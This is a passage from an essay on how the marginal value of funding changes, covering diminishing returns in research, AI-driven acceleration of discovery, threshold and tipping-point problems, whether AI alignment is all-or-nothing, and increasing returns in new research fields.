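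Cotton-Barratt also cited data on quality of life and experience curves for his own law, but experience curves support it less clearly than they seem to. They describe how the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. With a 20% fall per doubling, a product that costs $100 at first will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. The savings per item from each doubling are $20, $16 and $13, whereas under the logarithmic law they would stay the same. Measured this way, η is about 1.3 and the total saving per item can never exceed $100. But producers also make more items over time, so returns may well increase if one counts the saving across all items instead.

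### Causes other than accumulated effort

All these series compare progress with effort over several decades, during which other things also changed. Which change slowed research matters to a donor. If earlier researchers used up the easy discoveries, the field stays hard even after most of them leave. But the next researcher becomes more productive as soon as others leave if the slowdown came from researchers hindering each other.

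Duplication is the clearest example of researchers reducing the value of each other's work. When ten companies race to make the same molecule, nine of them may add almost nothing. This waste depends on how many are working at the same time, and very little on the total effort since the field began. For this kind of waste, yearly spending would be a better measure of crowdedness than cumulative spending, even though research achievements are permanent.

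Johan Chu and James Evans found another effect of size in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to displace old ones. Their explanation is that when there are too many papers to read, researchers rely on the ones everyone knows, so good new ideas are less likely to get attention. This would slow a large field even if plenty of easy discoveries remained. However, citations measure attention, and the list of most-cited papers could also be stable because those papers were right.

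The burden of knowledge is harder to separate from accumulated effort because accumulated effort causes it. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that inventors were making their first inventions later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. A donor who funds such a field gets less for the money. But better textbooks, or a research assistant that has already read the literature, could reduce this burden, whereas discoveries that others have already made can't be made again.

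Incentives to pursue ambitious research may also have weakened. Scientists who need frequent publications to keep their jobs have reason to choose safe projects, and companies may prefer small improvements to existing products. In that case, the marginal return is low because of how people choose projects, and a funder who chooses differently might do much better than the field's average.

Progress can also come from inputs that a study leaves out of its count of researchers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Crediting the whole gain to model designers would greatly overestimate their productivity. Similar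 errors can affect the long series in either direction. Faster computers have helped corn breeders and chemists, so accumulated effort may have slowed those fields more than the figures suggest. But duplication and poor incentives may account for part of the slowdown, in which case accumulated effort slowed them less.

### Cheaper effort and changed curves

Economists based all these curves on the work of human researchers at human wages. In 2026, AI systems began producing research results at a small fraction of that cost. AI might supply the same kind of effort more cheaply, so that a field moves further along its old curve for the same money, or it might change the curve itself, for example by making easy what had been hard for people.

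If AI only makes effort cheaper, the logarithmic law still has a surprising consequence for neglected fields. Suppose a field has absorbed H dollars of human effort, AI makes effort k times cheaper, and funders then spend S dollars on AI work there. The marginal return to a dollar is proportional to

k / (H + kS)

Suppose one field has received $10 billion of human effort and another $100 million. Before anyone uses AI, the smaller field has a hundredfold advantage. Now suppose funders spend $1 billion on AI work in each field and k is 100, so that this work equals $100 billion of past effort. Total effort becomes $110 billion and $100.1 billion, and the advantage shrinks to about 10% because the new effort is so much larger than the old. If AI spending is instead a hundred times larger in the larger field, the hundredfold advantage remains. Past crowdedness can thus become a poor guide within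 a year or two, and the advantage then depends on where the AI effort goes.

That effort has had its most visible effect in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when they resolved at most four in a year. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

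The logarithmic model can accommodate such a burst, so the burst doesn't prove that the old curve no longer holds. The baseline problem in the previous section had a 10% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. If all 100 problems were like that and were open six months earlier, resolving 32 of them would take about 3.7 doublings, or a 13-fold increase in total effort. Although that is an enormous increase for half a year, it is modest when machines can do the work for a few dollars an hour.

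Prices do seem to have fallen that far. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published solutions or partial results for 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. The top of that range is about what it costs to employ a mathematician for a month.

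AI has also produced similar kinds of results to humans. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on djbinder's 300 most prominent problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though one might expect machines to excel at finding them because a computer can search through many cases. Leech and colleagues found a similar share among OpenAI's 372. This suggests that AI has so far supplied a great deal of cheap effort similar to what humans already provide.

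OpenAI's results hint that AI may have changed the curve of diminishing returns in mathematics. They covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in the field. If the company posed all 500, its model made progress on 18% of them, compared with only 8% of problems outside that group. Important problems have usually received the most human attention, so those still open should be harder than average. The model's better results on them suggest that what is hard for people is not always hard for AI. Another possible explanation is that important problems come with more published groundwork, which the model could use.

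Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much AI effort went into each problem, in units comparable with human effort, and nobody has published such figures. Continuing to track the rate of new solutions would also help. If AI has only added more effort, with returns diminishing as before, new solutions should become rarer unless that effort keeps multiplying.

### Uneven acceleration

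Public records show large differences in how much discovery has sped up across fields, although less expensive effort should speed up every field where people use it. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected about twenty data series on discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms, running up to August. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though this was before most of the results that djbinder counted. Seven measures of algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change.

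Some of those seven show long-run trends to which AI has contributed little or nothing. The best proven exponent for the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024. The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of slowing. How steady that progress looks depends on the scale, because a constant gain in rating points is a constant percentage gain in the odds of winning.

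METR's survey offers several reasons why AI might speed up some fields more than others. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on other problems, some tasks may suit AI better, and companies may keep their algorithmic discoveries secret. Only the second reason would imply that AI changes the curve by a different amount in each field. Spending would explain the pattern without any such change, and secrecy would mean that part of the pattern is not real.

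The vulnerability figures also support Rescher's point about quality. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. Severe flaws generally increased less than minor ones. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw, so the gap could close. For now, counting all discoveries would overstate how much more useful the work has become.

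Baselines are another weak point. Much of the excitement about AI and mathematics concerned a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the list's curator changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had settled some of these years before. METR's reconstruction also shows solutions increasing in 2024, before AI could have contributed much. djbinder's list of prominent problems is more convincing, since a solution to a famous problem rarely goes unnoticed.

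### AI research on AI

AI companies now use AI in their own research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's long record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computation and data, the fall should have slowed.

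This may have a more ordinary explanation than AI labour overcoming diminishing returns. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. The record fits this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI made its progress in later stages of training. If the gains of 2026 were partly delayed, the average rate over the whole period is more informative than the rate after February. With nine months at the faster rate, that average is only about twice the earlier rate.

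The choice of output measure matters here as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Indexes that combine many tests of ability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

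Better evidence on the two explanations comes from Anthropic, where METR examined the pace of research directly in November 2026. Progress there had roughly doubled, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the effect of additional research labour from a change in how much progress a given effort produces. Davidson thinks most of the speed-up came from additional labour, which would be movement along the curve. But METR also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and Davidson takes this as a sign that progress had become somewhat easier. He argues that the less of the speed-up one credits to AI labour, the more one should conclude that research itself has become more productive, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

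nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI labour was the main cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models went through a similar doubling in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same method had simply reached Anthropic later. On this account, human researchers found a new technique that changed the curve, and each company sped up once. Progress at Anthropic should then continue at its new pace, whereas if AI labour is responsible, it should keep accelerating as the models improve, unless diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power cancels out the extra labour.

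## What if nothing is gained until a threshold is reached?

Some projects have a threshold, a level of resources below which they yield little or none of their benefit. A bill that falls one vote short changes no law, and a vaccine that fails its final trial protects nobody. Research on corn seed, by contrast, produces benefits along the way, because better seed raises harvests a little every few years. Returns do not diminish on the way to a threshold, and a little more money may do no good for the project that has the least.

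### Value that comes at the end

In *Against neglectedness*, Cooper calls problems of this kind "clustered value problems". Cooper's examples include vaccines, cold fusion, lab-grown meat and the elimination of an infectious disease. Cooper adds that they differ from other problems in degree. In disease eradication, for example, every vaccination prevents some cases, but countries can stop vaccinating only when the disease is gone worldwide.

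Cooper argues that for a purely clustered problem, it doesn't matter how much others have already spent. People may well do the easy parts first, but if the job takes a fixed amount of work, the hard parts must be done too, and neither is any use without the other. Suppose a project costs $100 million and saves 20,000 lives once it is complete. Every $1 million is equally necessary, so one can credit each with 200 lives. Cooper would use this kind of average to judge the scale of a clustered problem. The good done by the next 1% of progress would be a poor measure, since it is zero until the last 1%, which produces the entire benefit.

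The argument works if someone will complete the project. If funders spend $20 million a year until it is done, an extra $1 million brings completion forward by about 18 days, whether it is given in the first year or the last. The size of this effect depends on the yearly rate of spending, not on how much has already been spent. At $2 million a year, the same gift would bring completion forward by six months. A small yearly budget can therefore still count in a project's favour. At that rate, however, this project would take fifty years and its funders might give up, in which case all contributions would again be equal, since none would achieve anything.

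### Tipping points and past results

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object to the way effective altruists assess charities that fight poverty. Evaluators work out what a charity has achieved per dollar, over its latest expansion if they have the data and otherwise over its whole history. They then expect the next dollar to do about as well, for as long as the charity can use more money. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It works for bednets, because one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when a small change in funding can make a huge difference to the result.

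The simplest case is a rock that two farmers can lift but one cannot. One farmer working alone achieves nothing, so the whole gain comes when a second joins. A landowner who judged further workers by the first farmer's output would expect nothing from them, hire nobody and leave the rock in the field. She should compare what groups of different sizes can do.

Harmful customs are the cases that matter to donors. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. Côté and Steuwer think female genital mutilation persists for a similar reason. Where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, and women have no prospects outside marriage, a family that refuses alone leaves its daughter worse off. The penalty shrinks as more families refuse. Once n families have refused, it disappears, and the rest soon refuse too.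 Persuading each of the first n − 1 families therefore does harm on balance, at least to the welfare of those involved, while persuading the nth brings the entire benefit of ending the practice.

An evaluator who measured such a campaign shortly before the tipping point would find no benefit, however close it was to success. Côté and Steuwer conclude that a poor score under this method is no evidence that the campaign is worse than a bednet charity, because the campaign would score poorly whether or not it was worse. An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake by rating the campaign highly a year after the custom ends, when it has a superb record but no work left to do.

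Some thresholds are easy to handle. A water treatment plant cleans no water until it is built, but engineers can estimate the cost of building it, and afterwards each day of operation does the same amount of good. Nobody knows in advance how much is needed to end a custom. Only China practised footbinding, so reformers there had no earlier success to learn from, and what ends genital mutilation in Eritrea may not end it in Afghanistan.

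Côté and Steuwer consider the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. It credits each farmer with half a rock. They reject it for most campaigns because calculating it requires knowing n. But a donor doesn't need the Shapley value, which divides up credit, to work out what a gift will change. If one farmer is already waiting at the rock, a second moves all of it, and if nobody else is coming, a lone farmer moves none of it, so half a rock is wrong in both cases. The donor needs the probability that a gift will complete the job, and can roughly estimate that without knowing n.

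Côté and Steuwer doubt that such estimates are reliable. They conclude only that donors may reasonably choose either a bednet charity, which has better evidence behind it, or a group such as Girls Not Brides, which campaigns against child marriage. If everyone chose the charity with better evidence, donors would regularly favour health and income over liberty and justice. Côté and Steuwer also suggest ways to tell promising campaigns from hopeless ones. Laboratory experiments indicate that change comes faster when opinion polls show people how many others want it, and when someone compensates the first people to break with the custom.

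### Reform and low-hanging fruit

Broi makes a related argument about political and social institutions in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*. He defines a systemic intervention as one whose marginal returns increase at some large amount of resources. He argues that effective altruists could overlook such interventions because they usually assume diminishing returns and advise funders to pick the "low-hanging fruit" first. In Cotton-Barratt's gold mine, a seam deep underground may be so rich that the miners should ignore the nuggets on the surface and start digging together.

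A funder who always takes the easiest gains can spend money as it arrives and needs to consult others only to avoid duplication, but one who wants to push a reform over a threshold may have to save for years or pool money with others. Broi illustrates this with two donors, Alice and Bob, who each choose between a reform and an easy project. The figures are the total good they do together.

| | Bob funds the reform | Bob funds the easy project |
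|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the reform | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice funds the easy project | 0.6 | 1 |

If Bob funds the easy project, Alice adds 0.4 by joining him and nothing by funding the reform. If he funds the reform, she adds 2 by joining him and 0.6 by funding the easy project. Bob's money therefore makes the easy project less attractive to her and the reform much more attractive. They could talk to each other, and Broi thinks effective altruists generally would. But he worries that people who expect diminishing returns everywhere would underestimate the reform or never consider it.

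Easy gains may also make a reform harder later. Broi cites the argument that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the poor people most likely to lobby the government switch to the charity's service. The state then faces less pressure to improve its own service, and a movement for lasting reform becomes less likely.

Broi admits that uncontroversial examples of systemic interventions are hard to find. A law either passes or it doesn't, but nobody knows how much campaigning it will take. Donors to a well-funded election campaign can reasonably think that each gift slightly raises the chance of winning, but by less than earlier gifts did. Expected returns then diminish even though the result is all or nothing.

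### When uncertainty smooths the step

This is the best reply to the threshold objection, and the same reasoning produced logarithmic returns for a problem of unknown difficulty. But it helps only at spending levels where the threshold might lie. In Cotton-Barratt's example of the Covid vaccine, $2 million could not have paid for delivering a vaccine to billions of people, whatever scientists discovered. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million therefore had almost no chance of supplying the world, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion had a substantial one.

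Early spending is often useful because it attracts more money, and Cotton-Barratt thought this could bring expected returns back towards the logarithmic curve. But governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million on Covid whatever the early work achieved. The first million would therefore have been useless only if no more money had followed. Since governments were sure to fund the rest, it could have been worth as much as any later million, or more if it started the work sooner.

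Similar reasoning applies to the project that saves 20,000 lives. Suppose it costs between $90 million and $110 million, with every amount equally likely. Each extra $1 million within that range raises the chance of success by five percentage points, which saves 1,000 lives in expectation, while an extra $1 million outside the range saves none. The figures below are for three versions of the project, with different amounts committed but not yet spent.

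| Already committed | Chance of success with no further gifts | Expected lives saved by the next $1 million alone | Gift that guarantees success | Expected lives saved per $1 million of that gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 0 | $100 million | 200 |
| $80 million | 0% | 0 | $30 million | 667 |
| $100 million | 50% | 1,000 | $10 million | 1,000 |

Under the logarithmic law, the next dollar would do ten times as much good at $10 million as at $100 million. Here it does nothing at $10 million, and a donor who could afford to finish any of the three projects would do the least good per dollar by finishing the one at $10 million. If the cost were more uncertain, the expected benefit would be spread more thinly over a wider range of funding levels. For example, if the cost might be anything from $50 million to $150 million, the next $1 million would save 200 lives in expectation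 at both $80 million and $100 million, but still none at $10 million.

### What other funders will do

So far in this example, nobody else has added money. If others will give more, and their decisions don't depend on the donor's, the next $1 million saves about 1,000 lives multiplied by the chance that everyone else's total ends up between $90 million and $110 million. Suppose the total for the project with $10 million has a 60% chance of ending up below that range, a 30% chance of ending up inside it and a 10% chance of ending up above it. The next $1 million then saves about 300 lives in expectation. If a government has promised to raise the $100 million project to $150 million, another gift to that project saves nobody. The current budget of the neglected project therefore doesn't determine whether a gift to it is worth nothing or a great deal.

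Funders may also react to each other. A foundation that plans to pay whatever is missing will pay $1 million less if someone else gives $1 million, and the gift then does only as much good as the foundation does with the money it saves. Budolfson and Spears describe a more general "hidden zero problem". The effect of a donation is the product of several factors, including how much the donation changes the charity's budget. If that factor is zero, the donation does no good, however effective the charity is. But a gift can also attract money, for instance by making a hopeless project look achievable.

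William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with leverage, which can handle such cases. EA Forum's *ITN framework* describes leverage as how the work already under way affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work. Existing work can therefore count in a cause's favour, though someone still has to estimate its effect in each case.

People may be better able to count on others to supply the rest when they know where the threshold is. For *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Every player lost €15 unless the group bought enough poker chips. When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, four groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding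 the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it could be anywhere from 140 to 160, none of the groups avoided the loss.

The change happened about where the theory predicted. After a few cheap chips, each further chip cost its buyer €1 and returned €0.05 to every player, so the buyer lost €0.95. If the threshold lies within a range of ten chips, one more chip inside the range cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is twenty chips, that chip is worth only €0.75. Buying is no longer in a player's own interest once the range is wider than about 16 chips. An altruistic donor would count the benefit to all ten players and keep buying, but would still have to predict what less altruistic funders will do.

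Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could help a group that started out very uncertain about the threshold. Groups of six played ten rounds and at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Learning in round six that it was between $108 and $132 increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent the loss. Learning that it was between $84 and $156 did not increase cooperation. If funders behave like these players, a study that sufficiently narrows the range of a project's possible costs may do more good than an early contribution to the project itself.

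### Which parts of AI safety are all-or-nothing?

People most often describe alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) in this way. Cooper listed it among the clustered problems, assuming that any flaw in a very powerful AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no, but still expect partial alignment to end in catastrophe. They accept that skilled engineers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, but argue that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time need not lead to an outcome that is 95% as good. They add that researchers can practise safely only on weak AIs, which differ in many critical ways from the first AI powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. *If AI alignment is only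 as hard as building the steam engine* makes the same point for a fairly easy version of the problem. A badly designed engine kills the driver at worst, so engineers can try again, whereas a mistake in the final step to superintelligence could kill everyone.

Others think partial success is worth a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* points out that AI has improved more gradually than some people feared, through many successive models, so researchers can correct their methods as they go and don't have to succeed at the first attempt. The optimistic essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* sets a lower threshold, which is building human-level AIs that people can trust and can then direct to solve the remaining problems. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also sets a standard short of perfection, defining a solution as becoming able to get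 a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI from some such systems.

Even if the outcome is all or nothing, the expected returns to research need not be. Research that raises the chance of success from 40% to 41% is worth a hundredth as much as success. Only someone confident that alignment needs far more work than anyone will do in time should consider such research almost worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view when they call it "wildly unrealistic" to expect today's immature field to deal with all those differences in advance. A donor's decision therefore depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. The success of gradual correction so far is weak evidence about that distance, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect researchers to learn a great deal about weak AIs.

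Some security benefits come only once a threshold is reached, while others build up gradually. A defence that the most capable states can still get through does little to stop them from stealing a company's models. The research organisation RAND has described a standard for stopping such attackers, and Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that meeting it is "currently not possible". Weaker safeguards can still stop less capable actors. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests. Each filter can prevent some misuse, though determined users may turn to a company that has none.

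For that reason, the value of some safety measures depends on how many developers adopt them. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this approach, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A lone pause would then have negative returns, like the first family's refusal of a harmful custom. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a new capability level triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

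Anthropic sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that it should not pause alone. It has also achieved something by acting first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require developers to publish such policies. But a pause may not reduce the risk at all until nearly every leading developer joins, whereas a published policy can be useful even if only one company has it.

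## Do new research fields have increasing returns?

Returns can increase even where there is no threshold. The first money in a new field may do some good, but less than the money that follows, because the people it pays are still working out what to do. Once the field has experienced staff and working methods, donors fund the best opportunities first and returns diminish. So as funding grows, total good rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, which economists call S-shaped returns. While the marginal return is still rising, the neglectedness heuristic misleads donors, because the next gift does more good in a field that has a little money than in one that has none.

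### Why the first money may do less

The essay *A cause can be too neglected* came out of research on three animal welfare problems that almost nobody worked on: the treatment of small fish used as bait, the stocking of lakes and rivers with fish for anglers, and the feeding of rodents to pet snakes. This neglect turned out to have drawbacks as well as advantages. Anyone who starts on such a problem has to build up the basic knowledge alone. A new organisation's staff are all beginners with no mentors, and they must win over donors who have never heard of the problem. A donor who discovered that suicide hotlines were very cost-effective would face few of these difficulties, since existing organisations could take the money and train others.

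According to the essay, this is a minor argument against new causes, and the value of learning about them can outweigh it. It is also a reason to be patient, because even if nobody can see a way to help baitfish today, the cause may still be promising once somebody has done the set-up work.

Those costs depend on what a new cause can reuse from related causes. A reader suggested that advocates for baitfish could draw on the animal movement's experience of campaigning against companies. The author replied that such campaigns need public-facing companies and customers who care about animals, and that the baitfish trade has neither. Experience of lobbying legislators would carry over better.

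Research fields borrow from each other too. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) fitted a contagion model, in which ideas spread from researcher to researcher, to six new fields. Newcomers took between 1.4 and 5 years to go from meeting the idea to publishing on it. In five of the fields, the model started with six or fewer people who had met the idea but not yet published on it. In carbon nanotubes, it started with about 500, because many scientists were already working on similar forms of carbon.

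Returns also increase within single organisations for other reasons. In *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* (80,000 Hours, 2015), Ben Todd points out that a lone employee has to do the accounts, the marketing and the actual work, while a larger organisation can hire a specialist for each. Some costs, such as legal registration, are the same at any size. Support also attracts more supporters, because an idea seems less strange when 1,000 people have endorsed it than when ten have.

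Todd's example was Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. It had five staff and about 1,000 pledges. Todd thought it might one day have as many members as there are vegetarians in rich countries, about 10,000 times the number it had then. Membership had doubled in 2014 and the cost per new member was falling, and Todd guessed that the next employee would achieve more than the last. The falling cost only partly supports this guess, because it could also come from spreading fixed costs over more members, or from members recruiting their friends for free. In either case, the next employee might achieve no more than the last.

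### Early work that attracts later resources

The main benefit of early work may be the people and money it attracts. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined young fields of research and advocacy that philanthropists had tried to grow, including bioethics, American geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. Funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, and these often worked. But case studies cannot show how fast the fields would have grown without the money.

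The first donor can do much more good if later funders follow. Suppose that $1 million of set-up work does no good by itself but leads other funders to move $10 million into the field. If each of those later millions does 20 units of good there and would have done 10 elsewhere, the first million adds 100 units, five times what any later million achieves directly. If nobody follows, the first million adds nothing. Set-up costs are therefore a reason to avoid an empty field mainly when a donor expects to remain its only funder.

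### One field or ten

The next example leaves out such followers. Suppose a new field with x million dollars does 100x²/(1 + x²) units of good, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 units. A donor has $1 million and can divide it equally among up to ten identical new fields.

| Fields funded | Money per field | Good per field | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | $500,000 | 20 | 40 |
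| 5 | $200,000 | 3.8 | 19 |
| 10 | $100,000 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Spreading the money over ten fields achieves only a fifth of what it could. If returns diminished from the first dollar, the ranking would reverse and the donor should fund all ten.

Concentrating money in one field helps only up to a point. In this example, the marginal return peaks when a field has about $580,000, and the average return peaks at $1 million. A funder with $10 million would get 99 units by funding a single field and 500 by giving ten fields $1 million each. It should therefore diversify, but not into more fields than it can bring to a useful size.

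A donor with $100,000 cannot bring any of these fields to that size alone, so what others have already given matters a great deal:

| Already in the field | Good done by the next $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| $200,000 | 4.4 |
| $500,000 | 6.5 |
| $1 million | 4.8 |
| $2 million | 1.5 |
| $5 million | 0.1 |

The empty field is a better choice than a field with $5 million, as the neglectedness heuristic predicts, but a worse choice than any funded field with less than about $2.4 million.

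If all the fields are empty, small donors do more good by acting together. Ten people who each start a different field with $100,000 do 9.9 units of good in total, but if they all choose the same field they do 50. They could agree on a field in advance, or use a platform that collects pledges only once enough people have committed. They could also hold a donor lottery, in which each pays in $100,000 and one randomly drawn winner decides where the whole $1 million goes. Each donor's 10% chance of directing $1 million has an expected value of 5 units, about five times what each could do alone.

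A large funder has more freedom, but its mistakes are more expensive. When returns diminish, a slightly lower opinion of a field justifies a slightly smaller grant, but when returns are S-shaped, it can change the sensible grant from about $1 million to nothing. As with thresholds, the effect of the first dollar is a poor guide. The funder can instead estimate how much of the problem a successful effort would solve, how likely success is and what a serious attempt costs, then rank fields by expected good per dollar over the whole attempt. Investors in new companies reason in a similar way. This approach works best for a funder that can afford several complete attempts.

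The three-factor formula breaks down for an empty field, where any gift is an infinite percentage increase in funding. A reader of *A cause can be too neglected* proposed calculating neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra dollar. Solvability would then be low for a small gift that would be used up by set-up costs, and higher for a large one.

### What the measurements show

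Bettencourt and colleagues also compared the number of papers published each year in their six fields with the number of authors new to each field that year. They found that papers grew roughly as a power of new authors. An exponent above 1 means that the number of papers per new author rises as more authors join each year.

| Field | Exponent | Papers per new author when new authors double |
|---|---|---|
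| Quantum computing, from about 1995 | 1.37 | +29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | +25% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | +9% |
| Quantum computing, before then | 1.00 | no change |
| H5N1 bird flu | 0.87 | −9% |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | −14% |

Four of the six fields thus eventually had increasing returns, but only in the number of papers, regardless of quality. The exponents also don't show that more researchers caused the rise. In quantum computing, the exponent rose after new algorithms and experiments had made the subject more promising, which would both attract researchers and make them more productive. Bettencourt and colleagues suspect that heavy funding and media attention explain the high figures for the two technological fields. The measure is also biased because it divides by new authors even though earlier ones keep publishing, so the ratio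 can rise simply because earlier authors accumulate. This may matter most for inflation, where authors arrived at a nearly constant rate for twenty years.

*Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) made a much larger comparison and found very little increase. It used more than 1.3 million papers to compare about 1,750 subfields of physics, mathematics and economics. A subfield with twice as many authors had only 1% to 5% more papers per author. If every appearance of an author on a paper counts as a separate unit of effort, larger subfields had slightly fewer papers per unit, so whether returns rise or fall with size depends on how one measures effort. Citations per author were 6% to 12% higher in a subfield of twice the size. Citations are closer to a measure of quality, but a larger subfield also has more people who might cite a paper. Most of these subfields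 were long established, so the figures are better evidence about the middle of the curve than about its beginning.

New fields seem to change structure as they develop. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) traced who had written papers with whom in nine fields. Scattered clusters of co-authors eventually joined into one network that contained most of the field, which they take as a sign that researchers now share questions, concepts and methods. This happened at 18 authors in bird flu research and at 6,285 in sustainability science, so there is no fixed number of authors at which a field forms. The study shows when a field formed, but not whether returns rose or fell afterwards.

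The best evidence on quality concerns university research groups. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) uses data from Britain's 2008 research assessment, in which expert panels graded each university's research in each discipline. In most disciplines, average quality rose with group size up to a breakpoint, then rose more slowly or not at all. Kenna and Berche's explanation is that each new colleague can collaborate with everyone else until the group is too large for all its members to work together.

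Kenna and Berche define "critical mass" precisely. In a group of N researchers below the breakpoint B, quality per head is a + bN, where a and b are constants, so total output is aN + bN² and one more researcher adds about a + 2bN. Above the breakpoint, if quality per head no longer rises, one more researcher adds a + bB. The two amounts are equal when N is half of B, and they call this size the critical mass. A new researcher adds less to a group below the critical mass than to one above the breakpoint, and adds the most to a group between the two. They estimated the critical mass at about 6 researchers in applied mathematics, 13 in physics, 20 in medical sciences and 2 or fewer in pure mathematics. For computer science, they found three candidates, 6, 16 and 25.

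These figures come from a single year and show only a correlation, which may arise because good groups grow. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation, arguing that quality would then keep rising with size and show no breakpoint. Their argument is not decisive, because a university's budget or need for teachers could stop a good group from growing. Rich universities may also have both larger groups and better researchers. In a later paper, *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) stress that quality does not jump at the critical mass and that small groups can do excellent work. They also acknowledge that citation-based studies had found no critical mass.

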